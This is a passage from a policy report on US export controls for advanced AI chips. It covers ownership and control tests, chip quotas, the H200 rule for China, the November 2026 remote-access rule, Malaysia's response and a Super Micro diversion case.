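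Legally, then, xAI's chips would belong to a company with no AI researchers, and Meta's building belongs mostly to investors. Neither arrangement hides anything, and both companies are American, so the export tests don't restrict them. But a registry that recorded only the legal owner would reveal little about who was using the chips, and one that listed the building's owner as the chips' owner would be wrong about Meta.

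The same structure abroad could complicate export controls. Suppose Singaporean investors set up a company that buys 10,000 chips, puts them in Malaysia and leases them all to an AI laboratory based in Beijing. No listed firm owns shares in the company, and its ultimate parent is in Singapore. The exporter would still need a licence if it knew about the lease, because the requirement applies to chips that are "for" a company with its headquarters in China. So the exporter has to know about the lease as well as the shareholders. A registry would need to record both the chips' owner and the laboratory, and preferably the lender too, since it could take the chips if the owner defaulted.

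It may also be unclear who owns a special-purpose company. In a typical investment fund, the investors supply nearly all the money while the fund manager makes the decisions. A Gulf pension fund might get the largest share of the profits while a manager in New York who put in 1 percent controls the company, and either could be counted as the owner.

#### Joint ventures

In a joint venture with two equal partners, each partner can usually block the other, but the 50 percent test still covers the venture if either one is listed. This makes the rule hard to avoid but can punish an innocent partner. BIS seems to have recognised the problem, because it issued a temporary licence with the Affiliates Rule. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the licence let exporters continue to supply certain joint ventures for 60 days if one partner was from the United States or another eligible country (mostly US allies)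 and was not itself covered by the rule.

The ultimate-parent test is unclear when a Chinese and a Singaporean company each own half of a venture, because the May 2026 guidance doesn't explain which one counts as the ultimate parent. A careful exporter would apply for a licence, but a less careful one might ask the partners to describe the venture as Singaporean.

#### Control by contract

A company can also control another through contracts, without owning any of it. Chinese internet companies have often used such contracts to raise money abroad in industries where China restricts foreign ownership. Chinese citizens hold the shares in the local business, while the contracts transfer its profits and control over its decisions to a company that foreigners can invest in.

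Someone could do the same with a data centre. A Malaysian family might own all the shares in a company whose contracts let a Chinese firm choose its managers, take its profits and decide who uses its chips. Under the 50 percent test, the company would have no restricted owner, even though the Chinese firm would control it in practice. The result of the ultimate-parent test would depend on whether a firm can be a "parent" through contracts alone.

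#### Moving the headquarters

A founder can also change the answer by moving the company. Suppose an AI start-up in Beijing sets up a new company in Singapore. The shareholders exchange their shares for shares in the new company, which then owns the Beijing business. If the new headquarters is only a mailing address, BIS can argue that the real one is still in Beijing. But if the founder and senior managers actually move, the company has a good claim to be Singaporean, even if most of its engineers and all of its shareholders are still in China.

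The November 2026 remote-access rule was written with this kind of problem in mind. It requires exporters to check whether a data centre's customers are owned or controlled by anyone located in China. According to National Law Review, this is meant to stop companies from escaping through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A founder who moved the headquarters but stayed in Beijing would still connect the company to China. A founder who also moved to Singapore might not, because the test depends on the owner's location, not nationality.

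The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but exempts certain recipients whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). These recipients must report monthly, which should make it harder to qualify with a US headquarters that is only an address.

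### Is ownership a good proxy for control?

The reasons for using ownership are mainly practical. A majority shareholder can normally replace a company's directors, so a majority stake is good evidence of control in most companies. Exporters can also look up the size of a stake, record it and show it to an inspector. Banks and large exporters already calculate ownership stakes to comply with Treasury sanctions.

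A fixed percentage is also fairer to exporters. Under the Affiliates Rule, BIS can penalise an exporter that didn't know its customer had a restricted owner. If the rule used a control test instead, an exporter could face penalties for misjudging how much undisclosed influence a minority shareholder had.

A firm that owns most of a data-centre company also has a financial interest in that company's success. The firm may be able to use the company's chips even if it has no formal right to them.

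The argument against an ownership threshold is that the people BIS most wants to catch can arrange their holdings to avoid it. L could sell a 1 percent stake in Q to a friend and keep running Q as before, and the Affiliates Rule would stop covering both Q and R. BIS asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent. But people could stay just below a lower threshold too, and it would also catch more companies in which the restricted firm is only a passive investor.

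Ownership can also overstate control. L is entitled to a quarter of R's profits but may have no say in how R uses its chips, especially if the Thai partner runs the company. R would still need a licence to buy them. A government might accept that result for export controls, since R can apply for a licence or ask BIS for an exemption. Adding all of R's chips to L's total would be a bigger mistake in an estimate of how much computing L controls.

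As a compromise, BIS's Affiliates Rule made majority ownership restrict a company automatically and treated signs of control as a reason to investigate. That seems sensible for a rule that thousands of exporters have to follow, though it depends on someone investigating. A regulator trying to determine who can direct a large cluster should care more about control, since it would have far fewer companies to examine and would have time to read their contracts.

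Most of the work in applying the 50 percent test is finding the owners. BIS expected the Entity List part of the rule to produce only about 170 extra licence applications a year, but exporters would have to check the ownership of many more customers to find out which ones needed a licence. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) concludes that exporters cannot comply without tracing each foreign customer to its ultimate beneficial owners.

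### What ownership registers can supply

Many countries keep registers of beneficial owners. Companies in the United Kingdom, for example, must publicly name anyone who holds more than 25 percent of their shares or votes, and anyone who controls them in certain other ways. Such a register can show a person's name, the kind of control they have and the date it began. If the company files honestly, it can also reveal some people whom a test based on parent companies would miss, such as the businessman behind Johor Compute.

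Beneficial ownership records can also connect companies that look unrelated. In the earlier example, a Chinese company secretly controlled five Singaporean companies with 4,000 chips each. If the same person were listed as the beneficial owner of all five, an investigator could find the group with a simple search, without visiting a data centre.

The 25 percent threshold leaves out some owners that matter for export controls. If three listed firms each owned 20 percent of a company, the Affiliates Rule would cover it because together they would own 60 percent, but their shares alone would not put any of them on a British-style register.

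Companies also supply the register's information themselves, so someone who uses a false shareholder can usually report a false beneficial owner too. The Affiliates Rule only partly solves this. If an exporter knows that a listed firm owns part of its customer, but not how much, it must find out the size of the stake or apply for a licence. This puts pressure on companies that refuse to disclose a stake, but it doesn't help when the exporter doesn't know the listed firm is involved.

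Investigators then have to look for other connections, such as shared directors, phone numbers, bank accounts or addresses. BIS began adding some addresses to the Entity List in 2024. In the Affiliates Rule, it said that companies providing secretarial or logistics services at such addresses could be linked to large amounts of diversion. A shared address is weak evidence by itself, since thousands of honest companies may use the same registration agent, but it can help an investigator decide where to look next.

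Access to ownership records has also become harder in some places. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that had opened beneficial-ownership registers to the general public, and in March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their owners. Singapore collects information on who controls its companies, but only public authorities can see it. A server maker selling to a new Singaporean company would have to ask the customer who owned it and could not check the answer against the register.

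## Limits on how many chips a country or company may receive

BIS normally decides on export licences one sale at a time. If 40 Thai companies each passed every ownership check and got a licence for 5,000 H100s, Thailand would have 200,000 H100s. A quota is meant to prevent this build-up. To apply one, BIS needs a running total of the chips the country or company has already received.

The most complete set of quotas so far was in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes its main tools as "absolute caps" (fixed amounts of computing power) and "relative shares" (percentages of what a company owns). The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).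 The quotas were never tested, but the rule's text shows what BIS would have had to count.

### Country quotas

The rule put countries into three groups, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). The United States and 18 close allies could get chips almost freely, China and other countries under a US arms embargo could get practically none, and every other country had a quota.

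According to an unofficial copy of the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, the quota was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. At about 15,800 TPP per chip, that is 50,000 H100s, or about a quarter of a percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. BIS would normally have approved licences until a country reached its quota and refused them afterwards. Countries that gave the US government certain assurances could have received up to twice the quota.

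BIS planned to calculate each country's total by adding up the TPP on all the licences it had issued for that country since the start of 2025. Chips that were licensed but never shipped would still have used up part of the quota. BIS tried to limit this problem by requiring a purchase order with each application and generally licensing no more than the amount ordered. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count, so two countries with the same licensed total could have had very different numbers of chips.

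Small orders needed no licence. One buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without one, or about 1,700 H100s, from all exporters combined. An exporter would not know what its competitors had shipped, so the buyer had to certify that it was under the limit and tell BIS when it reached the limit. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, which stopped a company from claiming a separate allowance for each subsidiary. But five companies with a hidden common owner could have received about 8,500 H100s a year between them.

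### Company-wide authorisations

Large data-centre companies could avoid the country quotas by getting approval in advance. A national authorisation covered one company in one country, with a limit that rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5,064 million (about 320,000) in 2027. These chips did not count towards the country's quota, so a country with two such companies could eventually have had 640,000 H100s on top of its 50,000. Applicants had to list their customers and explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country, for example by measuring reply times from nearby servers.

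Companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for a universal authorisation, which let them build data centres in most of the world. It had no fixed quota but set ceilings on where a company could keep its computing power:

- no more than 25 percent outside the United States and the 18 allies, which meant at least 75 percent inside them;
- no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group;
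- for American companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

A hypothetical American cloud group owns a million H100s, with 550,000 in the United States, 220,000 in Germany and Japan, 65,000 in Malaysia, 60,000 in India, 55,000 in Brazil and 50,000 in Thailand. These holdings are within all three ceilings. The group also owns half of a joint venture in Malaysia that has another 40,000. The table shows the group's percentages with the venture's chips left out, counted in proportion to the group's stake, and counted in full.

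| Ceiling | Left out | Half counted | Fully counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, at most 7% | 6.5% | 8.3% | 10.1% |
| All countries outside the allied group, at most 25% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 26.0% |
| Outside the United States, at most 50% | 45.0% | 46.1% | 47.1% |

So the group breaks zero, one or two ceilings, depending on how it treats the venture. Counting a joint venture can also help a company. If the group had 72,000 of its million chips in Malaysia, that 7.2 percent share would exceed the ceiling. Adding a venture with 40,000 chips in Japan would leave the number in Malaysia unchanged but raise the group's total to 1,040,000, lowering Malaysia's share to 6.9 percent.

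The rule counted chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities". That paragraph of the rule does not mention joint ventures, and a half-owned company may or may not be a subsidiary. It also omits sister companies, and a lawyer could have argued that BIS did so on purpose, because a definition elsewhere in the rule expressly includes "other subsidiaries of the same parent". Chips left out of the group's total would still have faced limits, because the Malaysian venture would have needed its own authorisation or part of Malaysia's quota.

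The percentages also depend on the group's total, which BIS could not have calculated from its own files because it includes chips in the United States that never needed an export licence. Authorised companies therefore had to report twice a year on the chips at each of their facilities, including those of their parents and subsidiaries, and account for any chips they had lost, broken, moved or sold. For the largest companies, these reports would have been close to a chip registry, but with quantities instead of serial numbers.

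### The H200 rule for China

In January 2026 BIS adopted a simpler kind of quota for China. It had normally refused licences for advanced chips there, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case decisions for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between a chip and its memory, which TPP does not measure. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800, but the newer GB200, at around 40,000, does not.

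The change applied only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still normally refused licences to supply Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere, so Alibaba had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Malaysia.

For each product, an applicant had to show that

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States,

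counting from when the product first went on sale to American companies. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to such customers, it could export up to 500,000 to China. A chip designed for China and never sold in the United States would have a limit of zero. The limit rises with American sales, so it would stop rising once American customers had moved on to newer chips.

The applicant supplies both figures, and BIS says it will routinely check them. Nvidia probably has the best data, but it still has to estimate where some of its chips end up after server makers buy them. A server maker applying for its own licence would need Nvidia's figures as well as its own.

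Applicants also had to certify that the exports would not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them, and that the chips were not for military users. The buyer had to describe how it would screen its customers and protect the chips. The laboratory that tested each shipment had to be based in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale. It could test a sample of its choice. These tests confirm the chips' performance, but BIS did not require the laboratory to record serial numbers, although doing so would have been an easy way to start a registry of chips sent to China.

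### What reached China

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had so far been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement also covered Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries of H200 chips in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By then, Beijing's import restrictions had become a tighter limit than the US quota.

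Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. According to those reports, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

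These figures are hard to reconcile. At Epoch AI's estimated 2024 prices of $25,000 to $32,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy between 75,000 and 96,000 chips, while 600,000 chips would cost at least $15 billion. Only a few months earlier, Kessler had described exports to Hong Kong and the mainland as minimal. Nvidia may not have recorded the sale of chips that were still waiting, or the 600,000 figure may be wrong. BIS should be able to find the answer in its licence and export files, but it does not appear to have published a total.

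A quota based on exports would count the chips in Hong Kong as soon as they left the United States, even if nobody had switched them on, so it would overstate the computing power Chinese companies had gained. It would also miss smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Negotiated approvals in the Gulf

The United States has also set limits for individual companies. Exports of advanced chips to most Middle Eastern countries already required licences before the AI Diffusion Rule, and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that this requirement stayed in force when BIS dropped the rule. The requirement gave Washington something to negotiate over with Gulf governments.

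In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had authorised sales to two AI companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and the state-backed Humain in Saudi Arabia. The approvals were for the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If a GB300 counts for about as much as a GB200, this is roughly 88,000 H100-equivalents, well above the basic quota of 50,000 that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given a whole country.

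The department made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements but gave few details, so outsiders cannot tell whether G42 and Humain have to report individual chips, totals for each building or the names of their customers. A negotiated approval can include stricter reporting than a general rule because BIS is dealing with only a few companies. But negotiated approvals are harder for outsiders to check, and the next government to negotiate may get different terms.

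### Review by Congress

Some members of Congress want a say in such decisions. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would make the administration notify Congress before licensing exports of advanced chips to China and certain other countries. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution, much as it can with large arms sales. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop a sale the president supported.

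The Act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren are the Act's Senate sponsors. Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the White House had added provisions on Chinese access to American chips in data centres abroad. In early December the Act was not yet law, and its wording could still change.

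Congressional review would not set a quota. A committee might see nothing wrong with a licence for 20,000 chips unless it knew that BIS had already approved 400,000, so it would need the same running total as BIS to judge the build-up.

### Are quotas worth the trouble?

The Biden administration wanted to let allied companies expand abroad while keeping the most advanced training in the United States. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimated that the 7 percent ceiling would still allow a trusted company to deploy hundreds of thousands of chips around the world. Without such a limit, a company could move most of its computing power to one foreign country through a series of sales that each looked harmless. By the time anyone objected, the data centres would already be running, and the host government would have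 some power over them. Quotas also gave other countries a reason to agree to American security terms, because they could get more chips in return.

When BIS dropped the rule under the Trump administration, it objected to the burden on industry and the diplomatic harm of giving partners "second-tier" status, according to *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025). The list of favoured countries did divide allies. It included Germany but not Poland, although both belong to the European Union and NATO. According to Mondaq, several prominent American technology companies opposed the rule, while other AI companies supported it.

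The rule also favoured large American cloud companies. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the 7 percent limit would have let it put about 350,000 in Malaysia, seven times the basic quota for the whole country. That allowance would have grown with every data centre Google built in the United States. A Malaysian company could have applied for a national authorisation for up to 320,000 H100s by 2027, but only if its government had reached an arrangement with the United States.

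Lack of data is a more serious problem for country quotas than for limits on large companies. Large companies can report their own chip inventories, but nobody has an equivalent inventory for Malaysia or Thailand. If quotas return, it would make sense to start with the largest chip owners and decide in advance how to count their joint ventures.

Even an accurate quota does not limit who rents the chips. The November 2026 rule that repealed the quotas addressed this with its 12-million-TPP limit on remote access.

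## Renting computing power across borders

Remote access means using someone else's chips over a network. An engineer in Shanghai can send data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. The chips stay in Malaysia under the same owner, so a record of where chips are and who owns them would show no connection with China.

BIS advised in January 2009 that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. That made sense for a law about shipments, but it became a problem when the United States began restricting chips because of what people could compute with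 them.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and to report foreigners who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would not have required a licence to rent out chips, and it does not appear to have become a final rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for chips in data centres abroad that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. It is an "interim final rule", so it took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026, while the bureau accepts comments until 19 January 2027.

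### The limit of 12 million TPP

An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to covered companies. Covered companies are those the 2023 ultimate-parent test already restricts, such as Chinese groups and their subsidiaries. BIS decides on applications case by case.

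The limit is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), but it takes fewer newer chips to reach it. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s, or five racks of 72, are enough.

The limit applies to the computing power that covered customers can use, whatever the size of the data centre. An operator with 20,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to Chinese companies is below the limit, while an operator with 1,000 that rents 800 to them is above it. The rule appears to add up the computing power of all covered customers, so two unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 400 H100s each at the same site would also exceed the limit.

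This is a small amount of computing power by the standards of leading AI developers. At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, and a cluster of this size could serve a capable model to many users.

A company could still rent 700 H100s from each of 30 unrelated operators, giving it 21,000 chips without any operator exceeding the limit. Using them all for one training run would be hard, because chips training a model together have to exchange results constantly over fast connections. Answering users' questions would be much easier, since each question needs only a few chips. Each operator would know about its own 700 chips, but nobody would have a record of the total.

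### When two data centres count as one

Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between sites that work together, even if the sites are only digitally linked. The 12 million TPP limit applies to chips at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

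Suppose an operator has two sites and rents 400 H100s at each to Chinese companies. Each site provides

400 × 15,800 = 6.32 million TPP,

which is well below the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.64 million, and the exporter needs a licence to send more chips to either one.

The best evidence of a link between two sites would be in the operator's systems. Cloud companies assign jobs to chips with a program called a scheduler. If one scheduler can send a customer's job to either site, or its logs include single jobs that used chips at both, the sites are sharing work. Other signs would be copies of the customer's data at both sites, or software that redirects requests to the second site when the first is busy. A contract for 800 H100s that doesn't name a building would also be suspicious. A common owner is much weaker evidence, because a company can run two sites separately,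 and an ordinary internet connection between them is almost no evidence.

An outsider can't tell whether two data centers are running as one cluster. Even a perfect chip registry would show only how many chips were in each building, so an exporter has to ask the operator whether they are linked, and preferably get network diagrams and scheduler settings as well as a yes or no.

Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping computing for covered customers separate from computing for other customers. An operator might also separate the two groups of 400 chips from each other. If the groups could not share work, the operator would probably be within the limit, although its Chinese customers would still have 800 H100s in total. Reconnecting the sites might need only a software change, so the result of one inspection would not stay reliable for long.

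### When the use changes after delivery

A data centre can buy chips for one customer and later rent them to another. US export rules already covered transfers within a foreign country, and BIS now treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as such a transfer, even if the chip stays in the same rack.

If a data centre in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for a local bank and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing, the operator needs a licence, even though the exporter did nothing wrong. WilmerHale notes that the requirement applies to anyone who has the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them, and that American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt. Exporters who ship chips without a licence must warn the recipient about the requirement.

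A takeover could have the same effect without a new contract. If a Chinese group bought a Japanese company that was renting 1,000 H100s, the customer's ultimate parent would then be in China. The operator might learn of the takeover from the news, or not at all.

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out that BIS did not define "significant volume" here, although the term can reasonably be expected to include anything above 12 million TPP.

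### Checking the customer's customers

The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and in US export law "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. Because such a rule could reward exporters for not asking questions, BIS expects them to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers and be able to show those checks to officials. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

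The checks must cover anyone in China or another embargoed country who directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. This is broader than the ultimate-parent test. If a Shenzhen resident owned 10 percent of a Singaporean customer, the check should reveal it, but the stake alone would not put the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be interpreting "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control without ownership. Under that interpretation, a Malaysian company secretly controlled by a Shenzhen businessman would count as Chinese if its provider discovered his control.

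BIS also counts computing power that a customer uses *for* a covered company. Holland & Knight quotes examples from the preamble, in which a customer with no Chinese parent trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them or provides models to it. A laboratory in Singapore that used 1,000 H100s to build a model for a client in Beijing would therefore create a compliance problem for its cloud provider. "Providing" models could cover much more, because many AI developers sell access to finished models over the internet. It is unclear whether one Chinese subscriber would be enough for the developer's computing power to count.

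### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that cloud providers could be useful intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, because they can keep records, verify some of what customers do and cut off those that break the rules. The November rule gives cloud providers a similar role, but the information goes first to the companies that sell them chips.

A cloud provider normally knows who pays the bill, how many chips the account has reserved and for how long, and roughly how much data goes in and out. Thousands of closely connected chips running at a steady load for weeks suggest a training run, while a load that rises and falls with the time of day suggests a model answering users.

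The provider usually can't see the code, data or model, and a power reading doesn't show who will get the finished model. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists questions an operator should ask, including who ultimately benefits from the computing. An operator mostly has to rely on the customer's word, company records and contracts to answer that question.

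A colocation operator, which rents out space and electricity for other companies' servers, knows even less. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, made this point in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) and added that most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements with their clients. Suppose a cloud company keeps its servers in a colocation building and rents them to 50 customers. If an exporter asks the building's owner about those customers, the owner may not know who they are. Under the rule, being unable to answer counts against the sale just as a refusal does, so the exporter would need to ask the cloud company.

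#### The exemption for recommender systems

The rule makes one exception based on what the chips compute. Covered companies can rent more than 12 million TPP if they use it only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos appear in a feed. BIS does not consider these the same threat to national security. The system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things, so one that also generates text, images or software does not qualify. The supplier must also report the arrangement to BIS.

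The report to BIS requires the information that providers find hardest to get, which is what a customer is using the chips for. The same H100s can train a recommender system or a language model, and either job can keep them busy for days. A provider could ask the customer to run only approved software or to let an auditor inspect its jobs. Without such checks, the provider's report mostly repeats what the customer promised.

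### Licences for five more countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS says these countries present an unacceptable risk of diversion. When reviewing applications, it will consider how well each country's export controls work and how much the country cooperates with US enforcement, according to National Law Review. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for deals between preapproved companies.

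Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from the five-country licence if the supplier reports every month. The reports must list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. As with the foundries' reports, the required details don't appear to include serial numbers.

The exemption covers buying chips but not renting them out. An American cloud company can receive 10,000 H100s in Johor without a five-country licence, but it would still need a licence under the remote-access control to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company.

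The November rule would not apply if those chips were in Virginia. According to National Law Review, the rule covers exports and transfers abroad, and chips installed in an American data centre have never been exported. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the American provider to identify the customer.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

US export law has long restricted what buyers do with goods after delivery, so one can argue that BIS is controlling the chips and that renting them out is one use of them. The argument is fairly strong for new shipments, because the exporter has to get the licence before the chips leave. It is weaker when a foreign operator signs a new customer for chips it already has, because the operator is only providing a service. BIS advised in 2009 that such a service is outside its rules.

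BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power to restrict foreign adversaries' use of technologies such as AI chips through the cloud. The House passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026, as Li (2026) reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. It had not become law by 18 November and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. WilmerHale takes BIS's support as a sign that the agency thought it needed the extra power, and considers it unclear whether current law allows every part of the rule.

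The rule's authorship is unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it, but the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. WilmerHale reads this as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

### Were earlier rentals already illegal?

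BIS also claims that some remote access has been illegal since 2023. The ultimate-parent rule of that year requires a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says the rule always covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning one that used more than half of the total computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

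The older control and the new one measure different things. The table applies both controls to one Chinese company renting H100s in a data centre abroad.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented by the Chinese company | Older control, as BIS reads it (over 50 percent) | New control (over 12 million TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | Covered | Not covered |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | Covered | Covered |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | Not covered | Covered |
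| 100,000 | 10,000 | Not covered | Covered |

A customer with 600 chips can therefore be covered while one with 10,000 is not. The older control may also be stricter, because BIS normally refused licences under the 2023 rule but will consider applications under the new control case by case.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". The words "for an entity" are broad enough to include a data centre built for a single Chinese tenant. But National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing power, and Wiley's lawyers say without qualification that US export controls did not bar remote access before November 2026. Even the rule's supporters have described the practice as something the law allowed. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes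 Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), and a loophole is normally a gap in the law rather than a violation of it.

A company that relied on BIS's published advice would have a good defence, at least for rentals that began before the 50 percent test was known. But to keep a Chinese customer after February, an operator has to apply for a licence and describe the service it is already providing. If that customer uses more than half of the data centre, the application could be evidence of what BIS considers a past offence.

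### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has the most to lose in South-East Asia, according to the Malaysian bank CIMB. In CIMB's worst case, data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of current construction is postponed. That would lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, as reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. This is a modest loss for an economy that grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but operators with many Chinese customers could suffer much more.

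The government first asked Washington what the rule meant. Investment and trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that 117 approved data-centre projects would hear about the requirements once the United States had officially communicated them (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said Malaysia would comply with the rules. It had also promised to tell data centres not to serve companies that the United States had recently blacklisted. (These included affiliates of Megaspeed, a Singapore company.)

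Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was more guarded, accepting the rule for American firms on 1 December but rejecting limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The five-country licence works in nearly the opposite way, exempting American groups and applying to everyone else. Malaysia can welcome other investors but can't give them American chips that BIS refuses to license. BIS has also said it may impose import restrictions or tighter export controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

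Malaysia does not yet have the records it would need to help with enforcement. Its trade ministry has no details from operators about their customers in China, because operators did not previously have to disclose them. The planned disclosure rules will cover only chips that fall under US export controls, and the government does not expect to introduce its data-centre bill until 2027.

On the day Anwar spoke, Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia's AI chips, so that Malaysian officials could record the chips and check whether anyone later shipped them elsewhere (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). Licence applications and the monthly reports on American groups should soon give BIS much of this information for new shipments. For chips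 that arrived earlier, Malaysia may have to ask the data centres. A list of importers also would not show who is renting the chips now.

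## Documented cases of chips and computing power obtained through companies abroad

Chinese companies have obtained American AI computing through firms abroad in several ways, and news reports often call all of them evasion. Suppose a company in Shanghai wants the use of 1,000 H100s that a Malaysian firm has bought. If the Malaysian firm secretly ships them to Shanghai, that is unlawful diversion. If the Shanghai company rents time on them in Malaysia, no chip moves, and until November 2026 US law generally seemed to allow it. An affiliate abroad might also buy chips for its own data centre, and the sale would be lawful if the ownership tests did not reach that affiliate. (Whether they reached Chinese subsidiaries in 2025 and early 2026 is disputed.)

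The best-documented cases are of alleged diversion, because prosecutors publish their accusations. Few have ended in a conviction.

### Super Micro's servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an unnamed South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be the end user. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan. The buyer then allegedly repacked them and had them shipped to China.

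The $2.5 billion figure covers the South-East Asian company's purchases. The department gives the value of what reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it was at least $510 million. At $25,000 a chip, Epoch AI's lowest estimate of Nvidia's 2024 prices, $510 million would buy about 20,000 chips and $2.5 billion about 100,000. The true numbers are probably lower, because servers contain other expensive parts and some held newer, more expensive chips.

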